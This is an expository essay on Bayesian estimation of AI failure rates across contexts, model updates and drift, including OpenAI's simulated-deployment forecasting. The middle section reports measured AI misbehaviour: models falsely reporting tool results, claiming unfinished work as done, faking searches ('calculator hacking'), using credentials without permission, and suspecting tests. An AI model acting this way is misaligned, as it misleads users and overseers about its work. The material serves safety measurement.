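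Reweighting fails for a context that nobody tested, because *p* is zero there and the weight is undefined. Suppose 2% of requests in use are in a language missing from the tests, and the rest divide evenly between routine and unusual. The tested contexts contribute 2.5 points to the overall rate, and the untested language could contribute anything from 0 to 2 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 4.5%. More trials in the tested contexts will not narrow that range unless the assessor has some belief about how the contexts are related.

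The formula also requires the correct share of use for each context. If the assessor knows only that unusual requests make up between 10% and 50% of use, the estimate can be anywhere from 0.59% to 2.55%. The formula also assumes that a context has the same failure rate in testing as in use. But the label "unusual" might cover odd spelling in the tests and contradictory instructions in use. The 5% would then be wrong, and adjusting the shares would not correct it.

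Narrower contexts make that assumption safer. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assess a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned movement. They count its decisions within an "operational slice", such as dry urban daytime driving at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with software version 5.2. A car that speeds up from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second enters another slice, so consecutive decisions in one journey can belong to different contexts. Their main result is that an assessor who tries to use a log cautiously can still make a dangerously optimistic claim if the log records failures without their type, so that an unnecessary intervention looks the same as a missed danger. A log without contexts has a similar defect, because nobody can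 reweight it by context afterwards.

### How contexts inform one another

If the contexts are treated as separate problems, a failure in one has no bearing on the others. This is often unreasonable. In a 1938 passage quoted at length in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024), de Finetti considered a person tossing two coins. If the coins look identical, the person may treat all the tosses as exchangeable. If the coins are completely different, tosses of one are irrelevant to the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one still influence the person's opinion about the other, but less directly.

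De Finetti called this kind of opinion partial exchangeability. The person's credences depend on the context of each trial but not on the order of trials within a context. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) gives the example of exam results that are exchangeable within each school but not between schools. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) points out that ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which the person ignores the group labels.

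De Finetti's representation theorem extends to this setting. If the trials are partially exchangeable over infinite sequences in *M* contexts, there is a joint distribution *μ* over the *M* failure rates such that any record with *k*ⱼ failures in *n*ⱼ trials of context *j* has probability

$$P(\text{record}) = \int \prod_{j=1}^{M} \theta_j^{k_j}(1-\theta_j)^{n_j-k_j}\, d\mu(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M).$$

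Given the rates, the contexts are independent, so data from one context can affect inferences about another only through *μ*. If the rates are independent under *μ*, the assessor learns about each rate only from trials in its own context. If they are all equal with certainty under *μ*, the assessor can pool every trial. Between these extremes, evidence from one context partly carries over to the others.

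Fortini and Petrone compare two forecasts of the next trial in a context, one from that context's own record and one from the records of all contexts. The second forecast's expected squared error, computed from the assessor's own credences, is never larger than the first's. Its advantage disappears as the context accumulates trials, because both forecasts converge on the same rate.

A hierarchical model is the usual way to choose *μ*. It treats each context's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution whose parameters *λ* are themselves unknown:

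$$\theta_j \mid \lambda \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \lambda), \qquad \lambda \sim h.$$

The assessor learns about *λ* from all the contexts together, and what they learn about *λ* informs their beliefs about each context. The model suits someone who regards the contexts themselves as exchangeable. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) calls this arrangement an exchangeable collection of exchangeable sequences and studies how well data can reveal the common distribution.

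Suppose the failure rates observed in many contexts average 1%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between contexts. The Beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation is roughly Beta(0.24, 23.5), which is very lopsided. About 45% of contexts have failure rates below 0.1%, and about 5% have rates above 5%. If all contexts are equally common, the contexts with rates above 5% produce about 39% of the failures.

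In a new context, an assessor starts with 1% credence that the first trial will fail. If it does fail, credence in a failure on the next trial in that context rises to 5%. If the first ten trials succeed, it falls to 0.7%. An assessor who ignored the other contexts and used a uniform prior would have 8.3% credence in a failure after ten successes. The common distribution counts for as much as about 24 trials, so it greatly affects the assessor's credence in a context with ten trials of its own and has very little effect in one with 10,000.

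### More contexts or more trials

Often the assessor wants the average failure rate over all the contexts that use might bring, including ones nobody has seen. Let the contexts' rates have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and suppose the assessor runs *n* trials in each of *J* contexts picked at random. The standard error of the observed average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{J} + \frac{m(1-m)-s^2}{Jn}}.$$

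More trials in the same contexts reduce only the second term. The table shows the error for 10,000 trials when the mean is 1% and the standard deviation between contexts is 2 percentage points.

| Contexts | Trials in each | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.10 |

An assessor who pooled the trials and treated them as i.i.d. would report an error of 0.10 points in every row. With five contexts, the actual error is nine times as large, and even unlimited trials in those five would leave an error of 0.89 points. The error is this large because the distribution of failure rates is lopsided. The probability that none of five random contexts has a failure rate above 5% is about 78%, so the tests will probably miss the contexts that produce well over a third of the failures.

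Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts gives the same answer. For these values, the correlation between two trials in the same context is about 0.04, so 10,000 trials in five contexts give about as much information as 122 independent trials, while 10,000 trials in 100 contexts give about as much as 2,000.

Benchmarks have this structure too, because their questions come in groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats questions, or clusters of questions, as random draws and applies the method to six openly available models that answered 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Only an analysis that accounted for the shared questions and the number of comparisons supported claims that one model outranked another. For conclusions about subjects outside the benchmark, the number of subjects matters more than the number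 of questions.

If the service will only be used in the same five contexts, in the same proportions, the spread between them doesn't matter and the average failure rate has an error of 0.10 points. The larger error applies if the service will also be used in new contexts, and calculating it assumes that these come from the same distribution as the original five.

Fortini and Petrone illustrate when that assumption is reasonable. A statistician may regard several hospitals as exchangeable if they give patients the same treatment, but should expect similar results only from hospitals with similar doses if each gives a different dose. Likewise, an assessor who knows that AI agents fail more often on long tasks can make the failure rate a function of task length. The forecast for tasks longer than any tested then depends largely on the shape of the curve the assessor chose.

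Results from tested contexts cannot confirm that untested contexts resemble them. Developers tend to test contexts for which they already have prompts and a way to score the answers, and these may be easier than the contexts users invent. If so, the error of 0.22 points for 100 contexts applies only to contexts that are convenient to test.

### A model update as a change of context

A software update can change the failure rate in every context at once, so Salako and Muhammad make the software version part of the slice. Applied strictly, this resets every count to zero with each release.

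Comparing overall failure rates before and after an update is not a safe alternative, because the context mix may also have changed. Suppose an update halves both rates in the running example, to 0.05% and 2.5%, and users respond by sending harder requests, so that the mix moves from 90/10 to 50/50. The overall failure rate rises from 0.59% to about 1.28%, even though the new version fails less often on both kinds of request.

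Reliability researchers have looked for defensible ways to keep some of the old evidence. Salako and Zhao describe work from 2020 on two cases: a new system that replaces an older one in the same environment, and a system that moves to a new environment after operating elsewhere. Later work that Salako and Muhammad cite extends conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars whose software changes. The assessor uses safe operation before the change as evidence, assuming that the change was an improvement. A related method adds prior confidence that the software has no faults, which helps when there is little data from after the change.

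Such an assumption can save thousands of trials. Suppose the old version passed 10,000 trials, which from a uniform prior gives 99.3% credence that its failure rate is below 0.05%, and the assessor has 90% credence that the new version is no worse. Credence that the new version's rate is below 0.05% must then be at least 99.3% + 90% − 100%, or 89.3%, whether or not the two beliefs are independent. Reaching that credence by testing the new version alone would take about 4,500 trials without a failure.

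Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the 90% figure, which the old version's trials do not support. Those trials may even count against the figure, because a more reliable old version is harder for the new one to match. The assessor needs evidence from earlier updates, or a way to test the new version in the old contexts before release.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI has tested such a method on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) choose random user messages from conversations with a model already in service. They keep each conversation through that message (the "prefix") and have the unreleased model write the next response. An automated grader then labels the response for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast of how often the new model will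 misbehave in that way. After the release, they apply the same grader to real traffic.

This method estimates the new version's failure rate under the old version's context mix. It doesn't require listing or weighting the contexts, because a random sample of real conversations already contains each context in proportion to how often it occurs. It assumes that users will have similar conversations with the new model, and that the new model behaves the same way in the simulation as in deployment.

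The researchers studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, which preceded GPT-6, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed this use of their data, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. They tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and 9 categories of model conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that it had not done.

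Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the measured failure rate rose in 13 of the 20 categories, so an assessor who assumed that each update is at least as good as the last would have predicted badly. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 responses. The old rate came from one graded response in each of roughly 200,000 conversations and had a 95% range of about 54 to 76. That estimate was precise but of little use for predicting the new rate, which the simulation forecast at 198.

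In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 category-release pairs, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Both figures are less impressive than they sound. The categories' rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so any method that can tell common misbehaviour from rare will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

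The simulation predicted whether a rate would rise or fall better than OpenAI's existing method, which tests each model on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among harmful-content categories whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing method in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the existing method's six misses concerned extremist content, where it made no prediction because every model had a failure rate of zero on the difficult prompts. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing method in 7 of 10. Across all categories with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

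The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous model's rates would, but the results did not support it. By the registered measure, which scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts, the simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (*p* = 0.66). It was better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is some evidence that the simulation detects large changes, but the split can only be made after the release, and it favours the simulation because it picks out the categories where assuming no change is least accurate.

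Some forecasts were made after release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts were not significantly better than those from the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.13). The revised forecasts were significantly better (*p* = 0.006), but the margin became slight (*p* = 0.047) after the researchers corrected an error that had weakened the older method.

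The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much better forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

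Running GPT-5.4 on two sets of prefixes, one from GPT-5.2's conversations and one from GPT-5.4's own, separated two sources of error. The difference between the two simulated rates reflects the change in what users sent the model. The difference between the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes and the rate in its real traffic reflects the artificial environment, which used different software to run the model and could not fully reproduce its tools. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

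For these releases, the context mix changed less than one might fear. Most of the error arose because the other assumption behind reweighting failed, that a context has the same failure rate in the test as in use. A conversation about arithmetic with a simulated browser is a different context from the same conversation with a real one. The mix matters more when the conversations are older. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They caution that their results do not show how the method would perform for a model with an entirely new ability, which would lead users to make new kinds of request.

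OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

Tools are a bigger obstacle when the model works as a coding agent, because it may change files and send requests hundreds of times in one task. For these tasks, a second language model simulates the tools. When it had only the conversation, a judge model mistook its results for real ones 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when it had access to the original task record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to outside services.

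The method is more dependable for comparing two models than for forecasting a rate, since both models are tested in the same contexts and the same artificial environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a comparison on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as using a credential without permission, in 34 responses from GPT-6 Astra and 73 from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, the new model's rate is between about 0.3 and 0.7 times the old one's. OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from its customers', so the ratio may not hold outside the company. In 9.6% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

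Forecasts can be checked against later results only if the method stays the same. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the GPT-5.6 system card because it had changed the simulation in the meantime.

Failure rates varied even within a single model version. When Williams and colleagues divided each model's real traffic by week, the failure rate in the typical category varied more within a release than between successive releases. Changes in what users asked may explain part of this, but OpenAI had also revised the standing instructions and made other adjustments while the models were in service. An assessor who recorded only the version number would have put all those weeks in the same context.

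## Failure rates that change without a recorded cause

If an assessor's log omits changes such as OpenAI's revised instructions, the assessor sees one long sequence of successes and failures in which the chance of failure can change at any time. If the assessor treats that chance as constant, conditionalisation still narrows the posterior, but around an average of the chances so far, which may be far from the current one.

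### Convergence on an average

Let the trials be independent, with chances of failure *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The law of large numbers does not require these to be equal. The observed frequency still approaches the average

$$\bar p_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t,$$

and the standard deviation of the difference is at most √(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*), just as if every trial had chance *p̄*. A constant-chance posterior depends only on the number of trials and the number of failures, so it narrows around this average at the usual speed. It does so even if no trial ever had that chance. A service that fails on 0.1% of its first million requests and 1.9% of its second million leaves the assessor almost certain of a 1% failure rate.

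The average failure rate is right for questions about the past, such as how many users have met a failure. It would also be right for the next request if that request were drawn at random from the whole period, as it effectively would be with a stable mix of contexts. But the next request comes from the present, when the failure rate may differ from the average.

Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of 10,000 requests and then, after a change nobody records, on 2% of the next 1,000. The expected total is 10 + 20 = 30 failures in 11,000 requests, or 0.27%. With that total, updating from a uniform prior gives a 95% credible interval for the failure rate of about 0.19% to 0.39%. The current rate of 2% is 34 posterior standard deviations above the posterior mean. If the rate stays at 2%, the cumulative frequency reaches 1% after 9,000 post-change requests and 1.9% after 180,000, because the 10,000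 old requests keep their full weight.

### Berk's theorem

This is a case of a more general result about misspecified models, which are models that don't include the true hypothesis. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that for i.i.d. data, under certain conditions, credence concentrates on the hypotheses in the prior's support that have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Berk called this set the "asymptotic carrier". Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version that covers models with infinitely many unknown quantities and gives rates of convergence.

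When the asymptotic carrier contains several hypotheses, the posterior may not settle on any of them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an assessor who considers only two biases, equally far above and below one half. Each toss moves the log odds up or down by the same amount, so they follow a random walk without drift and swing forever between strongly favouring one bias and strongly favouring the other. If the biases are 40% and 60%, each toss changes the log odds by 0.405. After 10,000 tosses, there is a better than 85% chance that the assessor favours one of these equally wrong hypotheses by more than 1,000 to 1.

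An assessor who spreads credence over every failure rate from 0 to 1 avoids this trouble, because only one constant rate is closest to the truth. Berk's later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), shows that posteriors behave well under mild assumptions for exponential models, which include models of trials with two outcomes.

Berk's original proof needs i.i.d. data, as Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, points out, and a changing failure rate breaks that condition. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, offer a preliminary extension to independent trials with different distributions, and *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response* (2014) looks for conditions under which the posterior concentrates in that setting. For successes and failures, the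 algebra is short enough to do directly. The average divergence of a constant rate *q* from the true chances is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} D(p_t \,\|\, q) \;=\; D(\bar p_n \,\|\, q) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} D(p_t \,\|\, \bar p_n).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals the average. The second term measures how badly even the best constant rate fits. In the example it totals 30 nats over the 11,000 trials, so the true chances make the record about ten trillion times as probable as the best constant rate does. This misfit doesn't affect the posterior, because conditionalisation only compares the available hypotheses with one another, and the 30 nats count equally against every constant rate.

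Shalizi extends the theorem to dependent and changing data, on the condition (among others) that each hypothesis's log likelihood per trial converges to a limit. A rate that changes once and then stays constant meets this condition, but a service that alternates between 0.1% and 2% in blocks, each twice as long as the last, does not. At the end of a long block, about two thirds of all trials have had the current rate and one third the other. The cumulative frequency therefore swings forever between about 0.73% after a 0.1% block and 1.37% after a 2% block. The posterior follows this frequency, as it did for the service that alternated between 1% and 5%, but never comes near 0.1% or 2%, this service's only two rates. The assessor's certainty that the frequency has a limit is again a deceptive credence.

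### Discounting old results

The simplest repair is to let old results fade. Before each update, the assessor multiplies both parameters of the Beta posterior by a discount factor *ρ* slightly below one:

$$a \leftarrow \rho\,a + x, \qquad b \leftarrow \rho\,b + (1 - x),$$

where *x* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A result that is *j* trials old then counts *ρʲ* as much as a new one. *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (2017) notes that the effective sample size levels off, for single trials at 1/(1 − *ρ*). With *ρ* = 0.999 the posterior never carries the weight of more than about 1,000 trials.

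In the example, the discounted estimate averages 1.30% when the constant-chance estimate is still at 0.27%, and it reaches 1.91% after 3,000 trials at the new rate. It also works for the doubling blocks, because the old rate has almost no influence about 5,000 trials after each switch, and those 5,000 trials become a negligible share of the record as the blocks lengthen.

In exchange, the assessor gives up convergence even when nothing changes. Once the prior has faded, the estimate is a weighted average of past results with variance

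$$\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\;p\,(1-p).$$

For *ρ* = 0.999 and a constant chance of 1%, the discounted estimate has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, whether after ten thousand trials or ten billion. For a chance of 0.1%, the standard deviation is 0.07 points, most of the chance itself. The Beta posterior has a somewhat wider spread, 0.31 points in the 1% case, because the discounted record enters it as 1,000 trials, although the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of 1,999.

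A factor closer to one lowers this floor but makes the estimate slower to react, so the best factor depends on how fast the chance moves. If the chance drifts at random around 1%, typically by 0.1 percentage points over 1,000 trials, the best factor is about 0.9997 and the error stays near 0.18 percentage points indefinitely. If the chance drifted a tenth as fast, the best factor would give a memory ten times as long and an error of about 0.06 percentage points. Discounting suits slow, continual drift, but the assessor has to know roughly how slow the drift is.

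If the assessor knows when a change happened, a single discount at that moment is enough. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, calculates the best one. The power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, which for failure counts means multiplying them by that power. Reznik scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With *N*₀ old trials, one unknown rate, and a divergence *D* of the current rate from the old one, the best effective number of old trials *E* satisfies

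$$\frac{1}{E} = \frac{1}{N_0} + 2D.$$

An old record of any length is worth at most 1/(2*D*) trials. This limit is about 10,500 after a change from 1% to 1.1%. It is about 31 after the change from 0.1% to 2%, so nearly all of the 10,000 old trials are useless. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the formula is a large-sample approximation and 31 trials at such a low rate would rarely contain a failure.

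Giving old data too much weight can be worse than ignoring it. An assessor who carries all 10,000 trials forward forecasts the next 1,000 results 25 nats worse in total than one who starts again from a uniform prior. Moderate errors in the weight matter much less. Reznik finds that doubling the best weight worsens the forecast by only about 0.15 nats for each unknown parameter, so a rough idea of the size of the change is enough. He also shows that discounting the whole old record is better than keeping a smaller part of it at full weight.

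The assessor could also try to learn from the record how much to discount. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) shows that pooling over many discount factors produces a memory that fades at a mixture of speeds. *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* (2018) adds a second Beta distribution to represent how stable the first one is. But beliefs about stability can also become too firm. In its tests on binary data, discounting those beliefs at a fixed rate restored the filter's ability to detect changes well, with a memory of only about five trials. A third level, which adapted that rate, lengthened the memory. Five trials may be enough for an outcome that happens half the time, but they contain almost no information about a 1% failure rate.

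### Looking for the moment of change

Discounting treats every old result with the same suspicion, even if the chance has been constant for a year. A change-point model instead assumes long constant stretches separated by abrupt changes, and keeps a credence for each possible time of the latest change. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give the standard method. Its central quantity is the run length *r*, the number of trials since the last change. With each new trial the run either grows by one or drops to zero. If the chance of a change is the same at every trial, *H* = 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the average length of a stretch, the update is

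$$P(r_t = r+1,\; x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\; x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r(x_t)\;(1-H),$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\; x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\; x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r(x_t)\;H.$$

Here *x*₁:ₜ is the record up to trial *t*, and *π*ᵣ(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the new result under a posterior based on only the last *r* trials. With a uniform prior and *k* failures in those trials, the probability of a failure is (*k* + 1)/(*r* + 2). Dividing each run length's value by the sum over all run lengths gives the credence in that run length. The forecast for the next trial is the average of the run lengths' forecasts, weighted by these credences.

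Let *λ* be 10,000 in the running example. A fresh start after trial 10,000 improves the forecasts by 25 nats, which is also the strength of the evidence for a change at that point. The low prior probability of a change at exactly that trial reduces this by 9.2 nats, leaving odds of about seven million to one in favor of a change there over no change at all. The estimate of the current rate is then close to 2.1%, with a 95% range of about 1.3% to 3.1%, which includes the true rate. The range is wide because the estimate uses 1,000 trials instead of 11,000.

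The hypothesis that the rate changed at a given trial starts with log odds of about −ln *λ*, and each later trial adds, on average, the divergence of the old rate from the new one. Dividing ln *λ* by this divergence gives roughly the number of trials needed to detect the change, shown here for *λ* = 10,000.

| Change in failure rate | Average gain per trial (nats) | Trials until a change reaches even odds |
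|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 0.041 | 220 |
| 2% to 0.1% | 0.016 | 570 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 2,400 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.00039 | 24,000 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 0.000049 | 188,000 |

An assessor is likely to notice a jump to 2% after four or five failures. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would take 24,000 trials, which is longer than the average stretch between changes, so the chance of failure will probably have changed again by then. Missing the move from 1% to 1.1% does little harm, but failing to detect a doubling could be serious if the failures are severe. Even a better analysis of the same counts would not detect it much sooner.

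Adams and MacKay tested the method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, where the drops in run length matched the visible jumps in the data. They also applied it to a record of rare failures, the coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more people in Britain between 1851 and 1962. Each new trial adds another possible run length, so the computation grows with the record. Discarding run lengths with negligible credence keeps the average computation per trial proportional to the typical length of a stretch between changes.

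If the assessor sets *λ* too low, the method treats a chance cluster of failures as a change and discards good data, while setting it too high delays the detection of real changes. When the frequency of changes is unknown, Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, recommend tracking the number of changes so far as well as the run length. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) uses a version that restarts whenever it detects a change. Earlier researchers had proved limits on that version's false alarms and detection delay for success-or-failure data in which the chance of failure stays constant between changes.

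### States that can return

A change-point model starts from nothing after every change. This wastes data if the system moves back and forth between a few conditions, for example when a server is sometimes overloaded. A hidden-state model gives each condition its own failure rate and each pair of conditions a probability *A*ᵢⱼ of moving from *i* to *j* between trials. The assessor never sees the condition and keeps a credence *w*(*j*) in each:

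$$w_t(j) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid j)\,\sum_i A_{ij}\,w_{t-1}(i).$$

The sum accounts for a possible change in the hidden state, and the likelihood then accounts for the new result. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) notes that the run-length update is essentially the same calculation, with run length as the hidden state.

Suppose the good state has a failure rate of 0.1% and the bad state 2%, and the chance of switching from either state to the other is one in 10,000 per trial. After a long run of successes, credence in the bad state levels off at about 0.5%, because the chance of an unnoticed switch offsets the evidence from each success. If a failure then occurs every 50 trials, that credence rises to 10% after the first failure, 47% after the second, 87% after the third and 98% after the fourth. By then the forecast failure rate is 1.97%. It rises this quickly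 because the assessor already knew the 2% rate from earlier periods in the bad state.

That advantage depends on the model including the right states. If the system moves to a new condition with a failure rate of 0.5%, this model will mostly classify it as the good state and forecast far too few failures. Learning the transition probabilities is also slow. With one transition every 10,000 trials, observing ten takes about 100,000 trials, even if the assessor can identify each one.

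For gradual drift, the hidden state can be a continuous quantity such as the logarithm of the odds of failure. One version that Duran-Martin and colleagues describe pulls the current estimate back towards the original prior before each observation. If the prior has mean *μ*₀ and variance *σ*₀², and the current posterior has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the new starting point has

$$\text{mean } \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\mu_0, \qquad \text{variance } \gamma^2\sigma^2 + (1-\gamma^2)\sigma_0^2,$$

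with *γ* between 0 and 1. A smaller *γ* means faster forgetting. They also propose a hybrid for systems that both drift and jump. It makes a gradual correction of this kind while the current stretch probably continues, and returns fully to the prior when that probability falls below a threshold.

### Letting credence move between hypotheses

Ordinary conditionalisation can reduce a hypothesis's probability to almost zero before the hypothesis becomes true. Shalizi compares the process to natural selection, with hypotheses as competing types and likelihood as their fitness. After 10,000 trials at a failure rate of 0.1%, the log-likelihood of the 2% hypothesis is on average 162 nats below that of the 0.1% hypothesis. If the rate then changes to 2%, the 2% hypothesis needs about 3,900 more trials to catch up. The remedy is to keep adding some probability to every hypothesis, however poorly it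 has fit the data so far.

A rule known as fixed share does this. After each update, every one of *K* hypotheses gives up a small fraction *α* of its credence, which the others divide equally:

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,w_i + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\,(1-w_i).$$

With two constant rates, this is the hidden-state model of the last example. The hypotheses can also be forecasting methods, such as a constant-chance posterior and a discounted one, and the assessor does not have to decide in advance which will do better.

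The rule amounts to a prior over sequences of hypotheses, and this gives a guarantee for any record whatever. A sequence that switches *s* times in *n* trials has prior probability (1/*K*)(*α*/(*K* − 1))ˢ(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. The mixture gives the record at least that fraction of the probability that the sequence gives it, so its total log loss exceeds that of the sequence by no more than

$$\ln K \;+\; s\,\ln\frac{K-1}{\alpha} \;+\; (n-1-s)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

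With 100 candidate rates that include 0.1% and 2%, and an *α* of one in 10,000, the bound is 153 nats for 100,000 trials divided about equally between those two rates, with ten switches. Forecasting the best constant rate, about 1.05%, would lose around 530 nats compared with forecasting the true chances. If the rate never changes, allowing for switches adds at most 10 nats to the loss over 100,000 trials. Each switch adds nearly 14 nats to the bound here, so the method assumes that switches are rare. The assessor also keeps some credence on every rival hypothesis, and so never becomes certain of any of them.

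Forecasters also use power discounting, which raises the credence in each hypothesis to a power slightly below one before each update, then rescales the credences to sum to one. *Dynamic dependence networks* (2016) applies this to financial models because credence otherwise tends to end up on a single model as data accumulate. The discounting shrinks the log odds between hypotheses a little at every step, so old evidence gradually loses its influence on them, as it does on the counts under ordinary discounting. With a power of 0.999, the 2% hypothesis would be only about 16 nats behind after the 10,000 good trials and would catch up about 330 trials after the change.

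### Change without limits

All of these methods restrict how the chance may change, and some restriction is necessary for past results to inform predictions. Suppose an assessor treats each trial as having its own chance of failure, unconnected to the others. Each result is then evidence only about the chance on that trial. If the assessor's priors for these chances are independent and uniform, their credence that the next request will fail starts at 50% and is still 50% after a million successes.

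When the failure rate can change without a recorded cause, more data cannot help, because one hypothesis fits any record perfectly. It sets the chance of failure at 1 on each trial that failed and at 0 on every other trial. No constant rate can match its likelihood, but it gives no prediction for the next trial.

Some changes in the failure rate don't affect the distribution of results. If the rate on each trial is either 0 or 2%, with equal probability and independently of the past, the results have exactly the same distribution as under a constant 1% rate. No test could tell the two apart from the outcomes, and prediction doesn't require it, since both give the next failure a probability of 1%. Changes matter for prediction only when they last long enough to affect several results in a row.

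When failures are rare, an assessor may need a long time to estimate the current failure rate. If a system fails on 0.1% of requests on average and its failure rate changes every 500 requests, it produces an average of one failure for every two stretches between changes. The assessor can still learn how failure rates are distributed across many stretches, as in a hierarchical model of contexts, but learns very little about the current stretch before it ends.

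### Checking for drift

An assessor can discover that a constant-chance model is wrong without having a better one. Under the model, given the number of failures, every order of successes and failures is equally probable, whatever the unknown rate is. In the running example, each of the 30 failures should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the 11,000 trials, so the last 1,000 trials should contain two or three of them. The probability that they contain 20 or more is less than one in ten trillion.

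The assessor can also forecast failure counts. After 10 failures in 10,000 trials and with a uniform prior, the constant-chance model assigns a probability below 1% to five or more failures in the next 1,000. The 20 failures that follow show that something is wrong long before the cumulative estimate has moved much.

Such checks are not part of conditionalising on an exchangeable prior. They indicate that the model should change but not what it should change to. A single server outage that makes 20 requests in a row fail would trigger the same alarm as a lasting rise in the failure rate, and the assessor can distinguish the two only by checking the logs or running further trials.

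Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64% if the failure rate hasn't changed. The assessor can avoid this problem by tracking the odds of a specific rival, such as a change-point model, against the constant-chance model. If the two start at even odds and the constant-chance model, including its prior, is right, the probability that the odds ever reach 100 to 1 in the rival's favor is at most 1%, however often the assessor checks.

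These checks need many trials when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, with a 5% risk of false alarm, the assessor needs about 18,000 trials before the change and another 18,000 after it.

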